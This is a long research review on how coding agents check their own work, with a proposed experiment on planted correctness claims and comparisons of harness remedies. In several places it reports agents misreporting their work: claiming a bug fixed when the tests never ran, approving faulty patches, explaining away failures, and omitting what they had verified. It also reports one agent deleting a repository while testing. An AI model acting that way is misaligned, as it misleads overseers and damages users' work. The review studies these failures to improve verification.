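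| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro's figure in the third column is lower partly because it already wrote test files on 62% of tasks.

GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 tasks and no longer solved 27 others. The new tests may have helped on some tasks and misled the model on others, but both changes could also be due to chance. The 27 newly solved tasks are 19% of the 141 that GPT-5.2 had first failed. When Yang and colleagues simply let Qwen3.6-27B retry tasks it had failed, it solved 16% of them.

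An agent that writes fewer tests therefore doesn't necessarily solve fewer tasks, at least on these benchmark issues. The experiment doesn't show whether reducing every kind of checking would be harmless, because the agents told to write no tests could still run existing tests and quick inline checks. Chen and colleagues also ran each prompt only once per task, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness.

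A prompt can change how much an agent checks its work even if it doesn't mention tests. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, gave six open models 24 small coding tasks with different instructions. When the prompt demanded unusually strong certainty, the models made a median of 1.75 more tool calls after they had already succeeded. All six models made more of these calls, and one run repeated a passing test suite six times. The extra checks didn't raise the success rate, but agents already solved over 96% of these tasks with the ordinary prompt, which left little room for improvement.

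Prompt wording can also lead agents to check less. On a task with an ambiguous specification, Weinberger and Hozez told the agent to make the smallest sufficient change and stop. It failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt. It failed because it hadn't read a file in the repository that contained the requirements, and rerunning a test based on the wrong requirements wouldn't have helped. Five runs per prompt are too few to establish the effect, but the failure is plausible.

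### Confidence or habit

None of these studies recorded an agent's stated confidence and its later tests on the same task, so we don't know how closely the two are related. Experiments outside coding show that a model's stated confidence can predict what it does next. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only then told them they could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the beliefs that guide a model's decisions, especially in capable models.

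*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found, however, that models often describe their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it, behaving as if mistakes carried almost no penalty even when the penalties are severe. The two findings are compatible because, in the earlier formula, a model can respond to p, the chance of a mistake, while ignoring L, the loss from a mistake. Kumaran's models would then withhold the answers they were least sure of, but would not withhold more when the penalty for mistakes rose. These experiments also let models choose only between answering and abstaining, whereas a coding agent can look for more information first.

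How much a coding agent checks its work depends heavily on the model and harness. In Chen and colleagues' original runs, the share of tasks in which the agent wrote new test files ranged from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 to 98.6% for MiniMax M2. For a given model, the share differed much less between solved and failed tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 85% of the tasks it solved and 80% of those it failed, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on about 98% of both. If models adjusted their test writing to a well-founded sense of whether they would succeed, these gaps should be larger.

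*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) similarly found, in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, that how much an agent validated its work depended on the agent and hardly varied with task complexity. On the same task, agents that put more of their steps into validation succeeded more often. But those agents may also have had better models, so the comparison doesn't show that validation caused the success.

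The harness can change a model's behavior considerably. Weinberger and Hozez ran the same models on the same tasks and prompts in two harnesses, and tests made up about half of all tool calls in Claude Code but 22% in PI.DEV. In Yang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.6-27B ran the repository's tests 12 to 16 times per run in SWE-agent and 4 to 9 times in mini-SWE-agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters more than the harness, and that the influence of the harness's prompts shrinks as models improve. However, their agents came from a public leaderboard where teams chose their own combinations of model and harness, so the two influences are harder to separate than in a controlled comparison.

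Training can change the habit much more than an instruction does. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen3.6-27B to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed, its costs fell by only 8.4%. They then trained the model on its own runs, cut off once its tests had passed twice on the same patch. The trained model stopped earlier without being told to. Its costs fell by 30% on average over six rounds of training, while the share of tasks it solved fell by 1.2 percentage points. Training on the same runs without cutting them off did not reduce costs. The researchers didn't examine whether the trained model had also become more confident in its patches, but greater confidence isn't needed to explain the result.

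Agents respond to some of what happens during a run. Chen and colleagues found that agents that had written tests ran them an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, probably because failing tests lead to more edits and more testing. Agents can respond this way only to problems they notice. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 spent almost the same share of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage as after a successful one, but it had usually not noticed the failure.

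On this evidence, an agent's stated confidence is probably a poor guide to how much it will check. Agents report high confidence in good and bad patches alike. How much they check varies widely between models and harnesses, even though all of these produce overconfident reviewers or unreliable self-tests. Habits set by training and the harness explain more of that variation than confidence does.

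That conclusion is about how much agents usually check. A user's claim that the code works could still make an agent check less on a particular task, just as a demand for certainty led to more checking, without changing the probability the agent would state if asked. Frequent checking also gives only limited protection against overconfidence, because an agent can rerun a narrow test out of habit, or find the decisive evidence and then disregard it, as the over-trusting judges did.

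## How to measure the effect directly

No published study appears to have planted a correctness claim in a coding agent's own task and then measured how much and how broadly the agent tested. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a study of models that continue each other's work, mentions that a false report of completion could make the next model skip something, but leaves the question to later research. An experiment could combine methods that researchers have tried separately.

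He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, came closest to measuring how a planted belief affects the breadth of tests. They added a false sentence to short programming problems, such as one implying that an input list was sorted, and had models write tests. The share of tests with an input that broke the false assumption fell by 9.6, 12.9 and 18.9 percentage points in three Qwen models, with the largest drop in the largest model. A true but irrelevant sentence had little effect, so the drop came from the content of the false one. But the false sentence was about the inputs, so it gave the models a reason to leave out unsorted lists, whereas a general claim that the code works would not. The models were also older, and they wrote tests on request instead of deciding for themselves whether to test.

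*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* comes closest to comparing how agents respond to true and false claims about their work. Agents submitted patches for 110 tasks, and a simulated reviewer then complained about one requirement. A hidden test showed whether the complaint was justified. The study counted how often agents broke a working requirement after a mistaken complaint and how often they failed to fix a faulty one after a valid complaint. However, the reviewer never told an agent that its work was right, and the study measured what happened to the code, not how the agents checked it.

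### Two versions of the code and four messages

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to show the delivery charge on a shop's order page, using the existing shipping function. The experimenter prepares two versions of the repository. In one the function is correct, and in the other it charges for an order of exactly 50. The documentation states the rule in both, and the existing tests pass in both, so the agent has to go beyond them to find the bug. Each version comes with one of four messages:

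- no message
- "The shipping function is in the checkout folder."
- "The shipping function works correctly as it stands."
- "The shipping function does not work correctly yet."

This gives eight conditions, and every task runs in all of them. The second message is a neutral filler as long as the two claims. It is a better comparison than no message because any sentence about the function may draw the agent's attention to it. When Xu and Wu sent agents feedback about their checks, a reminder without feedback accounted for roughly a third of the improvement. This design follows the paired cue design of Brown and colleagues, who also included a filler and found that a note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect.

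The claim can come from the user, from an earlier session or from the agent itself. *Handoff Debt* (2026) provides a realistic format for an earlier session's note, with lines for the changed files, the last test command, its result and the state of the work. In the published example the state is "unresolved; needs completion", which the experimenter could change to "complete". Every version should omit the test result, which would give the agent evidence and not just an opinion.

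A claim from the agent itself is harder to fake. Models judged a patch in their own turn more leniently only when they had actually written it, so an invented message may influence the agent too little. The experimenter could instead let the agent write the shipping function, save the run when it declares the function finished, and continue from there twice, once with that declaration and once with a neutral sentence in its place. Wang and colleagues similarly restarted saved runs to correct agents' false statements.

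The claim could range in strength from "probably works" to "definitely works". It shouldn't mention particular tests, because that can give the agent a good reason to choose different ones.

With three sources and three strengths, the full design has 44 conditions. It would take fewer runs to test the eight main conditions on every task, with the user as the source, and to vary source and strength on a smaller set of tasks.

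Each condition also needs several runs, because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Cuadron and Gupta ran every chain of requests eight times with each agent. The average attempt completed 51% of chains, but 71% of chains were completed at least once in eight attempts. A single cued run and a single uncued run can therefore easily differ even if the claim has no effect.

### What to count

For each measure below, the effect of a claim is the value with the claim minus the value with the filler, on the same version of the same task.

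| Measure | How to calculate it | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Final checks | number of checks after the last edit | verification effort |
| Requirements exercised | requirements that at least one check exercises ÷ all requirements | test breadth |
| Negative tests | tests with input outside the specification ÷ all tests | test breadth |
| Mutants caught | mutants caught ÷ mutants inserted | test breadth |
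| Causes examined | number of distinct causes the agent tried to rule in or out | debugging breadth |
| Failures acted on | failures the agent repaired, reported or investigated ÷ failures it saw | evidence weighing |
| Bugs missed | buggy versions submitted with the bug neither repaired nor reported ÷ all buggy versions | outcome |

Verification effort has to be measured as a count, because a yes-or-no measure would be useless for many agents. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the analysis software could read their commands.

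The experimenter also has to define what counts as a check. Xu and Wu's software separates runs of the project's own tests, scripts that return a pass or fail, commands whose output the model has to read, and commands that aren't checks at all. Its labels matched a person's on 92.8% of 111 commands. A count of checks after the last edit misses some checking, because an agent may test the shipping function before building on it. An agent that finds the bug will also edit the code again, which restarts the count. A second count should therefore cover every check in the run that exercises the function.

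An agent can run a test command without the test ever starting. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that broke a function the test runner needed in Django, a Python web framework. Neither of the two requested tests started, but the agent claimed to have fixed the bug. Those two commands don't count as checks of the requirement or as failed tests.

A test can pass without exercising the requirement it appears to cover. In another of Gao's cases, an object that passes text on to an output had to forward explicit requests to "flush", meaning to send any waiting text immediately. The agent instead made the object flush on every write, and explicit requests still did nothing. The official test wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had occurred, so it passed because the writes had triggered flushes. A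 stricter rule would count a requirement as exercised only if at least one check fails on a version of the program that violates it.

The share of negative tests can also mislead. If an agent cuts its tests from ten to five and keeps its one negative test, the share doubles even though the agent tests nothing new, so the raw counts should appear alongside the share. The share also doesn't show whether the agent tried the boundary input 50.

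Mutation scores normally exclude tests that detect an existing bug. Because the bug here was planted, the experimenter can repair it in the agent's final program, keep the tests that pass on the repaired version, and insert the mutants into that version. This keeps a test that expects free shipping at 50 and removes one that copied the faulty charge.

Evidence weighing is the hardest to measure fairly, since a run in which every test passes has no failures to act on. If the claim makes agents choose weaker tests, the cued runs that do produce a failure will also be an unusual sample. One solution is to save an uncued run when its first failing result appears, then continue one copy with the claim and another with the filler. Similarly, in *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they couldn't finish without outside help, marked the step at which an agent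 had seen enough to know it needed help, and scored what it did afterwards.

Dismissing a failure should count as acting on it if a test on the starting code supports the dismissal. Wang and colleagues recorded this in their study of features built in stages. It would also help to record separately whether the agent reported the output accurately, what it concluded about the code and whether it said the work was finished. In one of Gao's conditions, a model got the facts of a test record right in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32.

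### Separating bias from sensible trust

At the start of a run, the agent can't know whether it has the buggy or the correct version of the code. If the claim "works correctly" leads it to run fewer tests at first, it will do so on both versions. An experiment with only buggy code would show the harm from running fewer tests but none of the benefit, so an agent that ignored every claim would look best. Including the correct version shows how much needless testing and editing the claim prevents.

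| How the agent treats "works correctly" | Buggy version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | same checks as with the filler | same checks as with the filler |
| Trusts it sensibly | fewer checks at first, but the usual response if one fails | fewer checks and needless edits |
| Trusts it too much | missed bugs cost more than the saved checks are worth | fewer checks and needless edits |
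| Discounts evidence | explains away a check that fails | little difference |

The second and third rows differ only in costs, which the rational baseline from earlier can supply. Let q be the chance that code with the claim is buggy, m the increase in missed bugs on buggy code, L the loss from a missed bug, and s the average cost of the checking that the claim saves. Leaving needless edits aside, the reduction in checking is worthwhile when

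s > q × m × L.

In the earlier example, q was 0.22 and L, the loss from a missed bug, was equivalent to 20 tests. If the claim raises the share of missed bugs by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.22 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.44 tests per task. Believing the claim is worthwhile if it saves the agent one test per task. If the loss from a missed bug is equivalent to 200 tests, the expected loss is 4.4 tests, and believing the claim to save one test is a mistake.

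The experiment can measure m and s, but q has to come from records of real claims. For notes written by agents, q may be high. In *Scrouting* (2026), one agent explores a repository and hands its findings to another that makes the repair. Of 249 handoffs that claimed to include a command reproducing the bug, only 50 did. In 174 of the others, the command passed when run on the unrepaired code. These claims were about finding a bug, so they don't give q for "this works", but they are a reason not to assume that such notes are usually right. An extra condition could tell the agent how often notes of this kind have been true, say 60% or 95% of the time. A sensible agent would test less when told the higher rate.

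Telling the agent that the function doesn't work helps distinguish suspicion from skill. Let h be the share of buggy versions in which the agent repairs or reports the bug, and k the share of correct versions in which it leaves the function working and reports no bug. Balanced accuracy is (h + k) / 2. If this message raises h and lowers k by the same amount, balanced accuracy doesn't change, so the agent has become more suspicious but no better at telling good code from bad. If "works correctly" lowers h without raising k, the agent has become worse at telling them apart.

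### How many tasks the experiment needs

In this example with invented numbers, an experimenter runs each buggy task twice, once with the filler and once with the claim "works correctly". The agent catches the bug only with the filler in 20% of these pairs and only with the claim in 10%. In the other 70%, both runs end the same way.

McNemar's test, which Gloaguen and colleagues used to compare prompts, considers only the pairs that differ. If the claim loses b bugs and gains c, the test statistic is

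χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Write B and C for the expected shares of pairs in which the claim loses and gains the bug, here 0.20 and 0.10. The number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

n = [1.96 √(B + C) + 0.8416 √(B + C − (B − C)²)]² / (B − C)²

= [1.96 √0.30 + 0.8416 √0.29]² / 0.10² ≈ 233.1,

which rounds up to 234 pairs. The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.8416 from the 80% chance. With 234 pairs, the claim should lose about 47 bugs and gain about 23, giving χ² = 24² / 70 ≈ 8.2. Chance could bring the two counts closer together. If 70 pairs differ, the result is significant only when the split is at least 44 to 26, and about one experiment in five would fall short of that.

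The required number of pairs depends on both shares. If the claim loses 30% and gains 20%, the net loss is still ten points, but the extra noise raises the number to 391. If it loses 17.5% and gains 12.5%, the net loss is five points and the experiment needs 940 pairs.

The pairs must come from different tasks because, as Gao stresses, repeated runs of one task aren't independent tasks. Running 47 tasks five times would produce 235 pairs, but an agent that always overlooks the same bug in a task would contribute five nearly identical results. With several runs per task, the experimenter should average the results within each task, then test whether the differences across tasks favour the filler. Five runs of the eight main conditions on 234 tasks come to 9,360 runs. That is feasible for a large laboratory, given that Cuadron and Gupta's full benchmark involved about 448,000 requests.

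The bugs should be ones that agents sometimes catch with the filler, because the claim can't make agents miss a bug they never find. Pilot runs can identify bugs that agents catch about half the time, but those runs shouldn't count in the final comparison. Otherwise, a bug that agents happened to catch in the pilot would seem harder in runs with the claim.

With seven measures and several messages, some differences will look significant by chance. In the study with the simulated reviewer, 25 of the 85 main comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It would be best to name one main outcome in advance, such as bugs missed after "works correctly" compared with after the filler. The experimenter should also decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter in practice, as Xu and Wu did when they chose ten percentage points.

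### What could distort the result

An agent may read "works correctly as it stands" as a polite instruction not to test the function, or not to change it. If it then ran fewer tests, it would be obeying, which would tell us little about what it believes. Small changes in instructions can have large effects. When Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code to resolve an issue that was already fixed, the share of runs in which it left the program alone fell from 60.5% to 36.5%. Every condition should therefore include the same sentence allowing the agent to run any test and change any file. Another condition could say "you need not test the shipping function" without claiming that it works. If the claim has an effect only when the permission is missing, obedience is the more likely explanation.

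A tight step limit can hide the effect by cutting off the uncued runs, which are likely to test more. Chen, Zhao and colleagues allowed 80 steps, enough for 98.5% of their normal runs and runs with temporary faults to finish. An experimenter can use pilot runs without a claim to set a similar limit here.

Harness rules can hide the effect too. If the harness requires a test run before submission, every agent will appear to check its work. Xu and Wu tried a harness that made the agent plan, carry out and then verify its work. Among runs without feedback, only 8.3% ended with no passing check able to detect the bug, compared with 23.8% in their ordinary harness. That left little room for any message to make a difference. The main experiment therefore needs a harness that leaves testing to the agent. A second harness with compulsory tests could show whether the claim still affects which inputs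 the agent chooses and how it interprets the results.

Agents may also suspect that they are in an experiment, and one that recognises a planted claim might test more carefully than it would for a real user. How often this would happen is unknown. The claim should sound like something a programmer would write and appear among other ordinary details, and each run should start in a new conversation. Where models write out their reasoning, the experimenter can count the runs that mention a possible experiment and report the results with and without them. Dropping those runs altogether would be risky, because the claim itself may cause the suspicion, and the remaining cued runs would then no longer be comparable with the others.

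Memory of the original project can have a similar effect, since an agent that remembers the correct code may notice the bug without testing. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes from their repositories almost word for word. Using new bugs in recent or private code would reduce this problem.

Language models will probably have to label some of the behaviour, such as which causes an agent examined, and they make mistakes. In *VeeReview* (2026), a model reported 77 times that a proposed change added no test, but 21 of those changes contained a test file. Gloaguen and colleagues' labeller found 75.0% of the behaviours that people had identified, and 80.5% of the behaviours it reported were correct. If a labeller finds only three quarters of the skipped checks in every condition, a true difference of 20 percentage points will be measured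 as 15.

Two labellers can also agree often by chance when most items belong to one category. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, two models agreed on 89.1% of steps about whether the agent was debugging, but their kappa was only 0.55 because most steps belonged to one category. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous, because they can create a false effect. A labeller that reads "the shipping function works correctly" in a trajectory may believe it, just as Brown and colleagues' judges believed the expert's note, and may then describe the agent's checks too generously. The experimenter should remove the message, and any place where the agent repeats it, from each trajectory before the labeller sees it. People should also label a sample from every condition, including steps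 where the labeller found nothing, so that the experimenter can compare error rates between conditions.

Counting with software avoids that problem but can introduce others. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the software called every test function without arguments, so tests written to run on a list of inputs crashed on every program, even the correct one. This error affected 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. Agents often use such tests to cover many inputs, so the same mistake here would discard some of the broadest tests and make careful agents appear to test narrowly.

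## Ways to keep agents checking

The right remedy depends on how a claim that the code is correct has changed the agent's behavior. If the agent runs too few tests, a reminder may be enough. If its tests are too narrow, it needs tests derived from the specification. Neither remedy helps if the agent sees a failure and defers to the user.

Researchers have tested remedies for all three problems, but not on coding agents that had been falsely told that code was correct, so the results show what improves checking in general. The remedies change the agent's instructions, what a checker sees, who does the checking, or the conditions the work must meet before the harness accepts it.

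*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tests 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The designs fall into four layers: initial instructions, reminders during the work, messages at completion, and review by a separate critic. The table splits the completion messages into requests and rejections. Its ranges run from the worst to the best design, averaged over the models, in percentage points of tasks solved.

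| What the harness adds | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction at the start to run the finished work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| Reminders to run recent changes | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
| A request to check again when the agent tries to stop | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13–1.20× for the best design |
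| A message rejecting the work when the agent tries to stop | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76× |
| A separate critic that reports defects to the agent | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25× |

Each average is based on roughly 600 runs, so gaps of two or three points between designs may be due to chance. Nearly all the designs are also compared with the same baseline runs. If those runs happened to go unusually badly, these designs all look better than they are.

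### Instructions to test more

Reminders seem to raise verification effort. In Terminal-Bench runs without any intervention, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit. After one type of reminder, agents ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the difference is large. The same reminder raised success by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Verified.

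One failure shows why extra effort may not help. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to fix overlong lines in a document by replacing words with synonyms from a list. After a reminder, it confirmed that the document compiled without warnings, but it never checked whether its replacements were on the list, and some weren't. In a run without the reminder, it checked the replacements and passed.

Naming a testing method in the prompt doesn't reliably help either. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for the compression format Zstd under 26 different prompts, including one with no testing advice. He ran each prompt 160 times and used hidden tests to check whether the programs were correct. The prompt without advice scored well above average. When Luu asked for test-driven development, which means writing tests before code, agents wrote twice as many tests and scored below average.

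The extra tests often left out the difficult cases. Zstd reads some data in the opposite order from how it was written, and agents often got this wrong. Many of their tests used data that is the same in both directions, so a program that read it in the wrong order still passed. Auditing had a similar weakness. Of 160 agents told to audit their finished code, 151 reported a problem and changed something, but they often repeated their original mistake in the audit.

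Luu also tested four longer sets of written advice, and the one Luu had written got the highest score of all. It asked the agent to list likely mistakes and alternative readings of the specification, then find a check whose result would differ between them. An agent whose tests are too narrow needs such a check. But Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, which comes from one model and one task. Agents also followed only part of the advice. One identified the reversed order as a risk but still tested it with data that reads the same forwards and backwards.

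### Telling the agent that its patch is wrong

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried a far more demanding instruction, which they call a self-verification hook. When the agent submits a patch, the harness inserts a page of instructions to assume the patch is wrong until the agent can prove otherwise. The agent must work out the correct result from the issue before looking at what its code returns, then write a throwaway script that compares the two. It may not take the expected answer from the current code. It must also look for the root cause, run the existing tests and work through edge cases such as empty, negative and boundary values.

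These audits didn't help Qwen3-Coder-30B, though in principle they address both low effort and narrow tests. With up to three audits per attempt, the model solved 184 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and used 4.6 times as many steps as a single attempt without audits, which solved 189. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. Since most of the final patches were wrong, the model must have approved a wrong patch in many audits. Blind retries solved 213 issues with about a quarter fewer steps than the audited attempts.

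Mohsin and colleagues don't report testing the hook's parts separately, so we can't tell whether a shorter version would have worked better. A stronger model might also make better use of the hook. But the result fits the earlier finding that prompts to look for bugs can make reviewers more suspicious without making them more accurate. The hook also can't correct an agent's misreading of the issue.

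### What the checker sees

Better information could help where instructions don't. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six models, chosen to be weaker than GPT-5.4, to accept or reject its patches. The most common defect was an omission, such as an unhandled case. On a first set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective ones when it saw only the patch, and rejected almost no good ones.

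The researchers then gave the reviewers an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and the work that might be missing, but nobody had checked whether the listed problems were real. GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones. On another 122 patches, the figures were 69% and 62%, little better than rejecting two thirds at random.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B judged all 122 patches correctly when the official test results were added to their prompts, but the same tests had defined which patches were good, so the reviewers only had to read the answer. Surprisingly, some reviewers still made mistakes. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the good patches even with the official results, possibly because its prompt also contained unchecked warnings about possible problems.

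Outside a benchmark, a reviewer doesn't have official tests. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model write a test for each patch and kept the test only if it failed on the unpatched code for the right reason. They also used automatic code analysis. When neither method could settle a case, Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, judged it. This system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones. The small reviewer made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

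The generated tests were more useful when they failed. Patches that failed such a test were defective 82% of the time, while those that passed were good only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all patches in the set. A harness that accepts work as soon as one new test passes would therefore gain very little protection.

Hiding the code can also help, since models wrote better tests when researchers showed them only a description of what it should do. It is less clear whether a reviewer should see the agent's account of its own work. Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the agent's changes and others its full trajectory, including its claims to have tested things. Critics with the trajectory produced larger gains on Terminal-Bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified, and cost 29% to 43% more. All the critics had instructions not to trust the agent's claims, so the result doesn't show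 that such claims are harmless to a reviewer without that warning.

### A separate checker

Zhang and colleagues' critic was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started in a new conversation. It could run the agent's program but not change it. It listed the requirements, tested each one and reported any defects to the agent, which then had one chance to repair them.

In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a COBOL program for financial records into Python. Its own comparisons of the two programs all passed. The critic tried a payment larger than the payer's balance and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL version left out. The extra character broke the format of the record. The agent reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the hidden tests.

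On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design gained 9.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the best design in which agents checked their own work. On SWE-bench Verified, the two gained almost the same amount (6.6 and 6.2 points), so the critic's advantage there was its lower cost. Going from one critic to four raised average success on Terminal-Bench slightly, from 62.7% to 65.8%, at 1.33 times the cost.

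A critic's report is useful only if the agent can act on it. In another task, the critic correctly found that cancelled jobs didn't finish their cleanup, but the agent ran out of time before it could fix the fault. Even when an agent does finish a repair, nobody checks it in the standard design.

These experiments can't show whether the critic helped because it started in a new conversation or because it was a different model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* separates the two explanations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services from detailed specifications, and tests for them. The researchers then planted 46 bugs, one at a time, in a correct version of each service. The model's own tests caught 85.1% of the bugs, while tests written by a second copy of the model in a new conversation caught 95.4%.

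Both sets of tests caught most of the bugs equally often. The tests from the new conversation caught eleven bugs more often than the builder's tests did, and the reverse was true for one bug (p = 0.006). The builder had typically implemented a subtle rule correctly but never tested it. One such rule tied a payment's identifier to the user rather than to the login session, so that a retry after a new login wouldn't charge the user twice.

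When GPT-5.5 was the checker, its tests caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests, so a different model isn't automatically a better checker. But with only one pair of models, the effect of changing providers can't be separated from a difference in skill.

The new conversation may not be the only reason the second copy did better. The second copy also used up to 126,000 more tokens per service, and the researchers showed it, but not the builder, small artificial bugs that its first tests had missed. A checker that saw only the specification, not the code, still caught 90.6%. Every program the builder submitted was correct, so the study can't show how often an independent checker finds a mistake the builder has just made.

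### What the harness demands before submission

A harness can prevent an agent from stopping when it tries to finish. Zhang and colleagues' most effective message for doing this is that an automated check has found the task "NOT complete" and the agent should keep working. The harness runs no such check, and it sends the same message whether the work is right or wrong.

Agents did more after this message than after a request to look over their changes. The median agent took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6, and agents edited files in 86% to 96% of runs, compared with 38% to 66%. The message is a crude version of the "does not work correctly yet" condition in the experiment proposed earlier, and these results suggest that a claim about the work can strongly affect effort. But the message also included an order to continue, and the extra steps weren't necessarily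 tests. Cuadron and Gupta's failure message, by contrast, reflected real test results.

More checking can also damage finished work. In one Terminal-Bench task, agents had to set up a server that publishes each branch of a code repository as a web page. Qwen3.7-Max, told at the start to run its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the script that publishes the pages, and its attempt to rebuild everything failed. Kimi-K2.7-Code, asked to check again near the end, left test text on the live pages. Both models passed this task in a run without the extra instructions.

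Kimi-K2.7-Code's success on Terminal-Bench fell in 10 of the 13 designs that relied on agents checking their own work. The baseline score could have been high by chance, but the failures on the server task suggest having the harness run the checks on a copy of the work, so that a test can't break what the agent is about to deliver.

A harness can require evidence that a check detects the bug, instead of asking for more checks. Mohsin and colleagues did this in a search over up to eight candidate repairs per issue, each combining a place in the code with a way to fix it. The agent writes a script meant to reproduce the bug, and the harness runs it with and without the patch. If the script passes both times, it can't be detecting the bug, so the candidate gets no credit and the harness stops looking in that part of the code. Nearly half of the passing checks that Xu and Wu replayed would have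 failed this requirement.

The full search solved 264 of 500 issues, while eight ordinary attempts solved 234 and took more than twice as many steps. The researchers then removed one component at a time.

| Version of the search | Issues solved | Steps per solved issue |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 264 | 503 |
| No run without the patch | 237 | 665 |
| Four candidates instead of eight | 246 | 452 |
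| Keeps searching places already ruled out | 256 | 598 |
| No check of existing tests or of whether the script runs the changed lines | 261 | 511 |
| No early stopping | 264 | 728 |

The run without the patch matters most, since removing it reduced the number of solved issues by 27, nearly all of the search's advantage over eight ordinary attempts. The run works where the hook failed because the harness does the comparison and acts on it, so checking doesn't depend on the agent being unsure of its work.

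The requirement still can't correct a misunderstanding. If the agent reads the shipping rule as "free from 40", a script that checks for free shipping at 45 will fail on the old code and pass on the agent's version. The requirement also doesn't make the agent look for a second bug. A script that tests 50 can meet it while the function still accepts negative totals.

Training can improve the tests a model writes. Mohsin and colleagues gave a model some initial training, then rewarded it both for correct patches and for tests that rejected faulty versions of a patch. The share of 270 held-out issues it solved at the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%, compared with 39.6% when they rewarded only correct patches. On a fixed set of patches, its tests accepted 12.6% of the wrong ones, down from 27.0%, and 80% of the correct ones, up from 72%. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of artificial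 bugs of a familiar kind but only 74% of wrong patches written by other systems, which are closer to what a checker sees in practice.

### When the agent has already seen the failure

None of this helps much if the agent already has the decisive result in its context and discounts it. Brown and colleagues' judges discounted such results when they deferred to a false expert note. A one-line warning helped one judge, but also made that judge disregard true notes.

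In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen and colleagues studied a related failure, in which an agent sees that it can't finish the task but carries on anyway. For example, the agent has to edit a read-only folder, and only an administrator can change the permissions. Across eight models, agents almost always found the evidence that they couldn't finish, but 34.0% continued until they ran out of steps. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%.

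Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a monitor to the harness. When the monitor detects a pattern of errors that suggests the agent is blocked, it reminds the agent to consider what work is still possible and provides a partly completed report listing what has failed. In a test on 102 other tasks, the model asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs with the monitor, up from 16.3% without it. Its success rate on unblocked tasks barely changed, from 50.3% without the monitor to 49.0% with it.

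Collecting the evidence at the moment of decision therefore helps, though the model still failed to ask for help in more than half of the blocked runs. A wrong shipping charge is also easier to explain away than a read-only folder, particularly when a user has said that the function works. In the experiment with eight models, 35.7% of the reports didn't fully describe what the agent had completed and verified, so whoever takes over the work has to guess how much of it to trust.

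A stricter harness could reject any work that fails a check, whatever the agent thinks of the failure, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* shows that this rule can block correct programs. All 15 final programs were correct, yet 14 of them failed at least one of the independent checker's tests. Many of those failures came from the software fault that made valid tests crash. With the fault corrected, the rule would still have blocked 8 of the 15 programs. Excluding every test that also failed on the reference program reduced the number to 2, but a real project has no reference program.

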